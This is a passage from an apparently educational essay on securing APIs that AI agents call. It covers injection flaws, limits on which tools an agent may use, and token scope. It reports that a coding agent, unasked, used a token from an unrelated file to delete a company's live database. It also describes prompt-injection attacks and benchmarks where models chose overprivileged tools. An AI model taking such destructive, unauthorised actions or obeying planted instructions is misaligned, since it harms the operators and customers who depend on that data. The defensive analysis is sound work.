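*ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase* is one of many reports Anthropic has published on flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software. It concerns Studio, the web dashboard of Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. Studio has an AI assistant, and each organisation decides how much of its data the assistant may use. A request to the assistant names an organisation and a project. According to the report, the server looked up the organisation's choice and then read data from the project without checking that the project belonged to the organisation. A member of two organisations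 could therefore bypass the stricter one's choice by naming the more permissive organisation together with the stricter one's project. The refund service would have the same flaw if it checked one customer's right to a refund and then paid out on another customer's order.

In another report, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AM0R21ZY · supabase/supabase*, code in the user's browser turned the assistant off for certain projects with sensitive data, but the server did not repeat the check. The server needed to enforce the rule too, because a program that sends requests straight to it, as agents usually do, would bypass the browser check, even unintentionally. A person using the web page would never notice the problem.

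Operations can also be too general to check. Supabase Studio has one that runs whatever SQL it receives, and somebody reported it as an SQL injection flaw. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-24213* gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 but records Supabase's reply that the feature is intentional, since authorised users type the queries themselves: "Nothing is injected." Supabase is right that this isn't SQL injection, and database administrators do need to run arbitrary statements. But giving an agent this operation is equivalent to giving it `run_sql`.

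Supabase's *safe sql execution*, a guide for its programmers, instead lets users run any statement on their own database as long as there is proof that they wrote it. This test makes sense for a person at a keyboard, but it is little use for judging an agent, because an agent that misreads its task did write the harmful statement. An agent that connects with elevated rights can also leak the whole database after reading a planted support ticket, as Willison (2025) describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

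Parnas considered it a design error that one of his own interfaces specified more than its users needed. He was concerned that this limited how the program could be changed later, but an operation that can do more than its callers need also gives a faulty caller more ways to do damage.

### Bugs in the service itself

The induction depends on the code doing what the programmer intended. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a place in Studio where it apparently did not. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P · supabase/supabase* traces the fault to the table editor, which lets users filter rows and takes the filter from the page's web address. The code normally escaped filter values, marking them so that the database treats them as data. But to handle lists, it put any text that began with `ARRAY[` and ended with a closing bracket into the SQL statement unchanged, so an attacker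 could add SQL statements between the brackets.

The attacker would not need an account with access to the database. They could send a link to a logged-in user who had one, because the editor runs its query as soon as the page opens. Studio then passed the finished text to an operation that accepts several SQL statements at once and runs them with elevated rights. This overly general operation made the bug in the filter much worse. In Anthropic's example, the injected text creates a new administrator account, which it could not have done if the editor had used an operation that could only read rows from one table.

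The finding is only partly confirmed. The model found the flaw by analysing the code without running it, and according to the report, nobody had yet reproduced the attack on a working system. The model itself rated the severity "high". The report shows no rating from an outside security firm or from Supabase, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that those ratings exist only where the firm or the maintainer has provided one. Supabase acknowledged the report on 4 May 2026, which by Anthropic's definition means only that it responded. The patch is dated 3 May, a day before Anthropic sent the report, so it cannot have been a response to it.

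The flaw is still probably real, because the report quotes specific lines of code and Supabase changed how the program builds its SQL. Anthropic (2026) also reports that outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November, although findings that skip this review may include more false alarms. The flaw's severity is less certain. VulnCheck, which tracks software vulnerabilities, notes that Anthropic acknowledged Claude rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did.

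Stronger evidence comes from Ghost, a program for publishing blogs and newsletters. Its Content API lets callers read what a site has published, and anyone can call it because the key is in the site's own pages. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* describes how the service copied part of a caller's filter into the clause that sorts the results. An attacker could insert a yes-or-no question about the database and learn the answer from how the service responded, even though sorting does not display hidden data. Repeating this with different questions could reveal a secret piece by piece.

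Ghost's maintainers rated the flaw critical, and criminals exploited it. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) reports that researchers had identified more than 700 affected domains by late May, including those of universities and financial technology companies. The API offered the public only published articles, but the flaw let attackers read everything in the database behind it, including administrators' keys, which give control over a site's users and content.

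The website builder Plasmic had a similar problem with an operation called "Query for rows". According to Plasmic's *[SECURITY] Vulnerability in PostgreSQL/Supabase integration*, the operation allowed SQL injection whenever either the filters or the sort order was unset, and the sort order was unset by default. Plasmic fixed the problem the same day. It found no sign of abuse, but its logs went back only 30 days.

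Unlike `refund_order`, the three operations let somebody choose how to filter or sort. A placeholder can stand for a value such as an order number, but not for a column name or a sort direction. A service that offers such choices therefore has to assemble each SQL statement from pieces, and one careless piece is enough to allow SQL injection. A fixed statement needs no assembly, and a reviewer can check it by reading it once. It can still be badly written. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MEXHXGNE · supabase/supabase*, a second unconfirmed report about Studio, describes code that pasted a value from the web address between quotation marks where a placeholder would have worked.

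### How Google nearly eliminated SQL injection

Google's experience suggests that an organisation can prevent this kind of bug almost completely. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* argues that telling programmers to be careful does not work, because a large program has hundreds of places where a mistake is possible and even experts sometimes make one. Reviews and tests find only some of the errors. The article blames database interfaces that accept queries as ordinary text, because they leave every programmer responsible for keeping callers' data out of that text.

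Google therefore changed the interface to Spanner, its own database system, so that programmers must supply each query as a special type called `TrustedSqlString`. They can build one only from trusted sources, such as text written directly into the program, and have no function for adding arbitrary text to it. Values from callers must go in through placeholders. If a programmer passes an ordinary string as a query, type checks catch the mistake before an attacker can use it.

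According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, SQL injection is now "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code. This is Google's own assessment, and the article gives no before-and-after count of SQL flaws. It does give figures for cross-site scripting, a related flaw that lets a caller's text run as code in another user's browser. A large application such as Gmail used to have tens of these flaws a year. After Google introduced the same kind of special types for web pages, the total for all applications built on its standard frameworks fell to the low single digits. A small team maintains the tools for many thousands of developers.

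The trusted components still carry some risk, and Google assumes that programmers whose code has passed review are not deliberately evading the checks. But experts can examine a few components closely much more easily than they can examine every query in the company.

Supabase made a similar change in the patch that Anthropic lists as the fix for the table editor. Studio now separates safe pieces of SQL from untrusted ones, which include any written by an AI model. It should run an untrusted piece only after a user has seen it and clicked to approve it.

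Types like these keep a caller's text from becoming code, but they don't stop a programmer from writing harmful code. The statement that refunds all 200,000 orders, `UPDATE orders SET refunded = price`, would qualify as a `TrustedSqlString` if a programmer had typed it into the service. Google's frameworks also help to ensure that every internal request goes through an explicit authorisation policy. But according to the article, the policy's details usually depend on the application, so the shop's staff would still have to decide who may refund an order and when.

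## Limiting which operations an agent may call

Staff can limit what an agent can do before it sends any request, by choosing which operations to offer it. An agent that answers questions about deliveries only needs to look up orders and track parcels. A mistaken refund could cost the company up to the price of an order, but an agent without the `refund_order` operation cannot issue one, even if it misreads a message or an attacker misleads it.

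Before each step, the software that runs the agent gives the model a list of tools, with each tool's name, purpose and inputs. Shortening this list is not enough, because the model can still request a tool named in planted text. The software that receives the call must therefore refuse any tool not on the current list. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) makes this refusal a condition of its safety claims.

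### What agents do with tools they don't need

The shop could instead offer every operation and tell the agent to use the least powerful one that can do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents choose tools when nobody is attacking them. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios gave a model one task and six tools. All six could do the task, but three had more power than the task needed, such as administrator rights or access to other users' data. The model had up to five turns, and the narrower tools returned temporary faults such as connection errors.

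Six of the 11 models used an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30 percent of scenarios. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10 percent. GPT-5.2 chose such a tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrower tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. In separate tests on small models, an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool helped less once tools began to fail. After training against harmful requests, one of two small models improved slightly and the other got worse.

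The test is harsh because the faults affected only the narrower tools. But a shop that gave an agent both `run_sql` and `refund_order` would put it in the same situation whenever the refund service went down for a minute.

### Three ways to choose the list

The simplest method is to give each role a fixed list of operations. The delivery agent gets `get_order` and `track_parcel`, and a separate returns agent gets those two plus `refund_order`. The shop has to trust whoever wrote the lists and whatever directs customers to one agent or the other. A reviewer can read a list in a minute but must also know what else each operation does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a single action may affect other tools and outside services. If the shop's `cancel_delivery` operation automatically triggered a refund, an agent allowed to call it could issue refunds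 without access to `refund_order`.

Fixed lists work less well when an agent's role is broad. A general customer service agent would need `refund_order` on its list, so it could call that operation even when a customer only asks about a delivery.

Alternatively, ordinary code can use facts the shop already holds to choose the list of allowed operations for each task. It might add `refund_order` only after the customer has opened a return on the website. The shop must then trust the rules and every program that can change those facts, and the agent must not be one of those programs.

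A second language model can also read the request and choose the list. It can handle wording that programmers didn't foresee, but the shop then depends on the model's judgement in every conversation. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) warns that such a model may grant write access to a live database for a task that only involves reading. A cleverly worded task description could also cause it to grant too much access.

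Some products combine these methods. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports that two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, use both broad permission rules and a model's judgement of each proposed action. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts and revises the policies, while fixed rules determine which calls are allowed during the task.

According to Iyer and Suresh Babu, most earlier research shortened the list of tools for relevance or efficiency rather than safety. Tool descriptions add to the text a model has to process, and in their benchmark an agent with all 100 tools had to read about 22 times as much as one with a filtered list. Choosing tools for relevance can conflict with safety, because a refund tool is relevant to almost any complaint about an order.

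### When the customer then asks for a refund

Suppose a customer asks where the lamp from order 48213 is. The delivery agent looks up the order, reads the courier's notes and replies that the parcel arrived yesterday. The customer finds it, sees that the lamp is the wrong colour and asks for a $60 refund.

With a fixed list, the delivery agent has to pass the customer to the returns agent or an employee. If rules set the list, the shop can ask the customer to open a return, which adds `refund_order`. A model that chooses the list would probably add the operation itself after reading the new message.

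If the same agent continues, it gains the power to issue refunds after reading text from outsiders, here the courier's notes. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss clearing everything the agent has read and choosing its permissions again. They consider this secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. That loss would matter little here, because a new agent needs little more than the order number and the customer's request, so handing over to a new returns agent is a good default for the shop.

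The handover does not help if the customer is lying about the lamp. The returns agent needs `refund_order` to do its job, so preventing a wrongful refund again depends on the checks inside `refund_order`.

### An experiment with lists chosen by rules

Iyer and Suresh Babu give each tool a written contract. It states which facts the tool needs, which facts it establishes, how risky it is and which authorisations must exist before an agent may see it. A planner searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that reaches the goal, and the agent sees only the tools for the next step. The cost of a sequence is

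number of steps + λ × total risk

where a read-only step has risk 0, a reversible change 1 and an irreversible action 4. The operator sets λ. At λ = 2, an irreversible step costs 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the planner prefers any route of up to eight read-only steps. At λ = 0.5 the same step costs 3, and the planner would choose it over four read-only steps.

The benchmark has 182 tasks and 100 tools for email, calendars and files. In 80 of the tasks, a risky tool looks useful before anyone has authorised it. For each of these 80 tasks, Iyer and Suresh Babu planted instructions to misuse such tools, using three different wordings. The agent in the main experiment was a simple program that obeyed a planted instruction whenever the tool was visible.

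Every attack succeeded when the agent could see all tools, and also when it saw only ten chosen by keyword matching. The attack success rate fell to 75 percent when the agent saw only tools whose required facts were available, to 25 percent with an earlier version of the planner that ignored risk and authorisation, and to zero with the full method at λ = 2. The agent completed every task in all these conditions. At λ = 0.5, however, the planner sometimes chose a risky shortcut that the authorisation rule then blocked, and task completion fell to 89 percent.

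Iyer and Suresh Babu then ran seven language models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B, on the 80 tasks. For every model, attacks succeeded in 25 percent of trials with the earlier planner and in none with the full method. These uniform results reflect the benchmark more than the models, since the earlier planner exposed the risky tool in 20 of the 80 tasks and the full method never did. The zero is true almost by definition, because an agent cannot call a tool that the software refuses to run. The seven models were never given the full set of 100 tools, so the experiment does not show how many attacks they would have resisted unaided.

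When planted text could itself record an authorisation, attacks on the full method succeeded 25 percent of the time, so it did no better than the earlier planner. In the benchmark, reading an email establishes approval to delete it. A shop would want stronger evidence before offering refunds, such as a record that only the warehouse can create. It would also have to write accurate contracts for its own tools, whereas in the study the same two people designed the method, the tasks and the attacks.

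### Experiments with lists chosen by a model

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests AgentSandbox, a design in which a long-lived agent keeps the user's personal data and creates a temporary agent for each task. The temporary agent receives only the data and permissions that a model selects as necessary. Other components check its messages, and the system discards it after the task. The test used AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that other researchers built, which has 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging program Slack.

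In one test, the user asked how much they had spent in March 2022. The transaction records contained a note, supposedly from the user, with an instruction to make a payment first. The undefended agent sent $50. AgentSandbox's policy for this question did not permit payments, so the transfer failed and the agent returned to the calculation. The shop's delivery question has the same structure.

With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the undefended agent completed 83.8 percent of tasks when there was no attack, and 44.4 percent of attacks succeeded. (The paper's text gives the attack success rate as 58.84 percent, but that figure is the average share of tasks completed under attack.) AgentSandbox completed 82.0 percent of tasks and let 4.3 percent of attacks succeed. Zhang and colleagues did not test AgentSandbox's components separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from limiting tools.

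The comparison with a simpler defence, Tool Filter, isolates that effect better. Tool Filter first prompts the model to list the tools the task requires, then removes the others. It reduced the attack success rate to 8.9 percent, but the task completion rate fell to 71.2 percent because it sometimes removed a tool the agent needed.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, restrict the inputs as well as the tools. A policy for the question about the lamp could contain two rules:

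```
allow get_order when order = 48213
allow track_parcel when order = 48213
```

Progent refuses any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, then compares the two policies. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P permits. A change from P to P′ takes effect automatically if

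A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already permitted every call that the new one permits. Any other change needs approval. Adding `refund_order` for the lamp fails the test, because a $60 refund on order 48213 is in A(P′) but not in A(P).

When GPT-4o was the agent and also generated the policies, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks. Shi and colleagues report that task completion stayed about the same on both. Even when the initial policy was never updated, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell to 2.5 percent. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the agent, the rate fell from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

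In the main experiments, Progent automatically approved every proposed change to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not contribute to the 1.0 percent, which measures how well GPT-4o wrote policies. In a separate run on AgentDojo, a person reviewed the first policy and every proposed expansion, and no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of changes needed approval.

Progent and AgentSandbox both assume that the user is honest. In the shop, the user is a customer, who may be trying to get a refund that the shop does not owe. A policy written from the customer's request could allow refunds from the start, so the solver would not flag them. A dishonest customer would also approve an expansion of the policy, so an employee or a fixed rule would have to decide instead.

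### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

In AgentDojo, an agent can usually tell from the request which tools it will need. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such a change, covering shopping, daily life and software projects on GitHub. Each task also includes a legitimate instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying. The agents had 33 tools on average, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo.

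Both methods of limiting tools still blocked most attacks on these tasks, but they blocked most of the work too. The figures below are all for GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (Zhang and colleagues) | None | 83.8% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | Tool Filter | 71.2% | 8.9% |
| AgentDojo | AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 4.3% |
| AgentDyn (Li and colleagues) | None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
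| AgentDyn | Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but became necessary later. Progent can add tools during a task, but with so many available it often set the wrong permissions, and these errors accumulated until it was blocking almost everything useful. Progent did better with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model still completed only 25.0 percent of tasks with it, compared with 51.7 percent without it. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the study does not show how much a person's help would have improved the results.

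Li and colleagues also tested two stronger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and report that the defences remained ineffective. They used older models for their main results because newer ones have probably learned to recognise the standard attack in those tests. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may write better policies and may also need them less against simple attacks.

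The customer's change from a delivery question to a refund is a small example of the same difficulty. A shop with a few known kinds of request can avoid most of it with fixed lists and handovers, but a general assistant cannot, because nobody can list its tasks beforehand.

### Errors in policies that a model writes

A policy can be valid code and still permit the wrong thing. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured this by having a model write policies in a single attempt. Of the policies meant to forbid an action, 62.5 percent were wrong. Where access was supposed to depend on ownership, 60 percent left out that condition. In the shop, this omission would turn a rule that customers may see their own orders into a rule that they may see any order. The policies can also vary between runs, as Ma and colleagues point out, so a model that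 writes a correct policy once may later write a wrong one for a similar request.

People make such mistakes too. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how hard it is to verify even a short handwritten policy that allows access to only two folders. But a person writes a role's list once and others can review it, whereas a model that writes a policy for every task can make a new mistake each time.

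*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies, and that planted text may cause an update to loosen them. Shi and colleagues reply that the model writes the first policy from only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and that the solver catches every later expansion. They also tested planted text that urged the model to permit more tools while Progent approved all changes automatically, and the attack success rate rose only slightly.

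This addresses the concern about updates better than the concern about errors. The solver proves that a new policy permits no more than the previous one, but not that the first policy was right. If the first policy for the lamp question allowed `get_order` for any order number, every later policy could allow it too without approval.

Ma and colleagues give the model a smaller role. It answers five fixed questions about each proposed call, such as whether the user's request justifies the inputs, and permanent rules turn the answers into a decision. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo or AgentDyn with either open-weight model they used, MiniMax-M2.7 or Qwen3-235B. They did not rerun Progent for comparison. The decisions were 31 percent more consistent than those of a model that judged calls directly, but the answers still depend on how a model interprets the conversation.

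In their main example, Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but a planted note tells it to pay Eve instead. Both payments use the same `send_money` tool, so a list of permitted tools cannot allow one and block the other. The shop's `refund_order` avoids this problem because its only inputs are an order and an amount. The payment program sends the money to the customer who placed the order, and the agent has no field in which to enter Eve's name, even if a planted note tells it to.

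## Credentials and routes around the API

Suppose an agent whose only API operation is `refund_order` can also read files on the computer where it runs, and one of those files contains the password to an account on the orders database. The agent can then bypass the refund service's checks by connecting directly to the database, where it can run any SQL statement that account permits, including the one that refunds all 200,000 orders.

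### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder call the missing condition complete mediation, which means that a system checks every access to every object for authority. They consider it the main foundation of a protection system, and they say the checks must cover startup, shutdown, maintenance and recovery from faults as well as everyday use. In the shop, a programmer who has to repair refund records after a crash will probably write a script in a hurry and give it full access to the database. The refund rule should apply to that script as much as to an agent.

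The principle also requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request, since a service must know who the caller is to check the caller's rights. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the caller's rights may have changed since.

The proof that every refund stays between zero and the price depends on complete mediation, because it covers only changes made through calls to the service. A direct UPDATE bypasses the service and can break the guarantee. If the repair script wrongly set the refund on the $60 lamp to −60, the service would then approve a $120 refund, just as it would if it had accepted a negative request.

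### The usual routes around a service

Routes around the API are common even in organisations that have good reason to close them. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attacked two critical infrastructure organisations to test their defences. At one of them, a government services body, the testers found unencrypted passwords on an administrator's workstation, saved database connection files, and Amazon cloud keys with no expiry date. The testers had to break in to get these, but an AI agent running on that workstation might have had access to them from the start.

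The shop should look for at least four routes:

| Route | What a caller could do with it | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Database password in a file | Run any SQL that the account permits | Give the password only to the service, change any old one, and have the database refuse connections from other machines |
| Administrative API of the hosting company | Delete the whole database or the disk that holds it | Keep the hosting company's tokens off every machine that an agent uses |
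| Backups | Read every customer's records in the copy, or delete the copies that the shop needs for recovery | Store backups under a separate account that the live system cannot delete from |
| Service account that several programs share | Use the combined permissions of all those programs | Give each program its own account with only the rights it needs |

Refusing connections from other machines is the most reliable of these measures, because it works even if the shop never finds every copy of the password. It also stops any program that was using the database directly without anyone noticing, which is why Amazon's engineers planned in 1998 to withdraw direct access gradually.

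Another disadvantage of a shared account is that the database's log shows only the account's name. If the refund service, the nightly payment program and an agent all log in as `shop_app`, nobody can tell from the log which of them changed an order.

To find out what an agent can really do, the shop has to add up every credential within its reach. Let C be the set of those credentials, and let A(c) be the set of calls that credential c permits. The agent can make any call in

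⋃ A(c), taken over every c in C

which is the union of all those sets. A short list of tools reduces what the agent's own token permits, but it does nothing about a second token in a nearby file if one of the tools can read that file and another can send a request over the network. Coding agents usually have such tools, because they need to run commands on the computer where they work. For these agents, the shop has to reduce C. It can run the agent in an isolated environment that contains no other secrets, and it can have the gateway attach the token after a request leaves that environment, so that the agent never holds the token at all.

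### Token scope and lifetime

A token's scope can restrict which operations it permits and which records it applies to, and its lifetime is how long it works. The delivery agent's token might permit only `get_order` and `track_parcel`, for the customer in the conversation, for 15 minutes. If the agent leaked it, whoever found it could look up that customer's orders and parcels until it expired. A token with no restrictions would expose every order until somebody noticed the leak and cancelled the token.

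A short lifetime mainly protects against tokens that people leave where others can find them. The cloud keys that CISA's testers found would have been useless if they had expired the day after somebody saved them. A short lifetime helps much less when an agent goes wrong while holding a valid token. At the speed alleged in the file deletion described earlier, a caller could work through every order in the shop before a 15-minute token expired. Only a narrower scope or a limit on the number of requests would reduce that damage.

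The warning about remembered checks also applies to token lifetimes. Many services accept a signed token until it expires without checking whether its holder still has the same rights, so the token is in effect a remembered check. If an employee logs in at 11:50, receives a token that lasts an hour and loses their job at noon, the token still works until 12:50. The shop can shorten the token's lifetime, or it can have the service look up the employee's current rights on every request, which is slower but ends access as soon as those rights are revoked.

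### The confused deputy

Narrow tokens do not help if a caller can get a program with more authority to act on its behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* named this problem, using what he calls a "nearly true story" from about 1977 about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write files there so that it could record which language features people used. A customer who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the debugging output to replace the billing records.

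A privileged program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to use that authority on their behalf. The compiler had both its own permissions and those of the customer who ran it, but it had no way to specify which to use for a particular file.

Hardy considers having the compiler reject suspicious file names and finds no version that works. Rejecting every file name in SYSX might block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The billing file was also not the only sensitive file in SYSX, so a check for specific names would need revising whenever somebody added another. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in SYSX.

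Tymshare's first fix was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing for each file whether to act under its own authority or the customer's. Under the customer's authority, the request to overwrite the billing file would have failed. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and permissions other than file access raised the same problem.

Hardy prefers capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify an object and give permission to use it. A customer who wants the compiler to write output to a certain file gives it a capability for that file. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

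The shop could use the same idea for refunds. When a customer opens a return for the lamp, the website could create a token valid for one refund of up to $60 on order 48213 and give it to the agent. If a message then persuaded the agent to refund order 48214, the refund would fail, because the agent would need a token for that order as well as its number.

### Whose identity reaches the service

The wrapper that turns an agent's tool call into an API request must present an identity to the service, and the choice of identity determines whether the wrapper can become a confused deputy.

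In the simpler design, the wrapper has its own account, which might be allowed to read every order because the wrapper serves every customer. If a customer asks about order 50117, which belongs to somebody else, the agent calls `get_order`. Because the request comes from the wrapper's account, the order service allows it and returns the other customer's name and address. To prevent this, every wrapper the shop builds would have to repeat the order service's ownership check, even though a service is supposed to keep such rules in one place.

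In the other design, the wrapper passes on a token that identifies the customer. The order service rejects the request for order 50117 because that order belongs to someone else, and its log records which customer made the request. This is the better default when a person is using the agent, but a job such as the nightly payment run needs its own account because it doesn't act for any particular person.

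Passing on an identity is also risky. Hardy points out that people who run a program lend it their authority, and that Trojan horses, harmful programs in disguise, exploit this. An employee who lends an agent a token good for everything the employee may do takes the same risk. If the agent reads a planted instruction in a support ticket, it can carry it out with the employee's full rights. The Supabase leak that Willison described also depended on the agent having more authority than the stranger whose ticket it was reading.

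The service can reduce both dangers by requiring that the agent and the person each have permission. With the notation above, it accepts a call only if the call is in

A(agent) ∩ A(person)

which is the set of calls that both may make. If the agent may refund up to $500 and an employee using it may refund up to $300, the limit is $300. A wrapper with only its own account would have let that employee refund $500, and a wrapper that passed on only the identity of a manager with a $2,000 limit would have let the agent refund $2,000. The rule still cannot tell a request that the employee wanted from one that came from planted text, if both are within the two limits.

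### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. A coding agent deleted its live database on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Crane, the company's founder, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to that account, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

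The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers test changes. It ran into a mismatch between credentials. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, which is the storage that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. For this it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent then sent Railway's API a request to carry out one operation, which amounted to this:

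```
volumeDelete(volumeId = "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The volume held the live database. The API required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane found that it had also deleted the volume's backups and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

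When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken its safety rules. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent did it, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation when someone asks for one. The rule that the agent quoted is more informative. It prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of source code, unless the user requested them. Read literally, it did not cover a request to a hosting company. Written instructions have gaps like this, and no software was enforcing this one.

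After more than 30 hours, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes the announcement and describes the data as restored, apparently in full.

Railway gave its own account in a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Until that week, a `volumeDelete` request through the API took effect at once and could not be undone, while a deletion made in Railway's web dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours. Railway added the same 48-hour window to the API, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. It promised to reconsider how customers create tokens, so that each token's level of access is obvious.

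### Where Crane and Railway differ

Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that customers cannot restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers four levels of access. An account token covers everything a customer has, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be narrowed to one environment. The fourth, OAuth, lets outside applications act for a user with permissions the user has granted. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

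A writer for The Daily WTF, a website about bad software, went through Railway's process for creating a token. The token's scope depended on where in the product the writer created it. Railway offered only a handful of scopes and did not let users choose individual operations. So Crane was wrong that every token had unlimited reach, but right that Railway offered no way to limit a token to changing domains, the restriction that would have mattered most.

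Railway's narrower tokens might not have saved the database. If Crane had limited the token to staging, the request to delete the live volume would have failed. But PocketOS presumably needed custom domains for its live service, and a token limited to the live environment would still have permitted `volumeDelete` there. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's forum after the incident, one participant still wished for scoped API keys.

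Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Backups stored this way don't protect against deletion of the volume. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups, and that the agent's request only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

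Both could be true, because Crane was writing before the recovery and relied on the documentation and the dashboard, whereas Railway knew about copies that its customers could not see. The recovery proves that a usable copy survived, although Abdelwahab does not say which one Railway restored. For three days, however, PocketOS had to work as if it had lost three months of data. A customer needs to know beforehand that a backup exists and how to restore it. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer who had accidentally wiped a live database cited Railway's post and asked for the same kind of recovery.

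### An API that offered little protection

The agent at PocketOS used Railway's API as designed and did not bypass it. It sent a valid token and a correctly formed request for a published operation. Abdelwahab says the API handled the request as it would have handled one from a developer's command line or an automated script.

Putting an API in front of a system therefore achieves little by itself, because an API operation can give nearly as much power as direct access to the disk. A single `volumeDelete` call could destroy everything the company had stored, and the caller had no way to reverse it. The worst result of one `refund_order` call, by contrast, is a wrong refund on one order, and the shop may be able to get the money back.

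Railway had put its protections in the dashboard, where a person deleting a project must confirm the deletion and can undo it for two days. Its API had no such delay for volumes. Supabase Studio's restriction similarly applied only in the browser, so programs could bypass it by calling the server directly.

The shop has the same exposure if it rents its database from a hosting company. Even with a flawless refund service, it could lose the orders table to an agent that finds the hosting company's token. The harm may have little to do with the agent's task. In the PocketOS case, the agent was working in staging and used a token meant for web domains.

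Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server. Users log in through a browser and choose which projects to share, and the tokens are short-lived and not stored on disk. Abdelwahab adds that the server offers only predefined tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This claim is too strong, because a predefined tool can still be destructive, and an agent that connects through the new server can still use an old token if it finds one. The server improves security only for customers who also remove the tokens already in their files.

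A narrow token is also not enough when the task itself requires a dangerous operation. In *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*, Alger (2026) quotes Darren Guccione, the head of a security company, who argues that an agent with a properly scoped token could still turn an unverified guess into an irreversible action. Guccione's company has an interest in selling controls against such actions, but his argument is sound. If the agent's job had been to delete unused volumes, its token would have had to permit `volumeDelete`, leaving only a delay or a person's approval as protection.

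### The Kiro outage at Amazon

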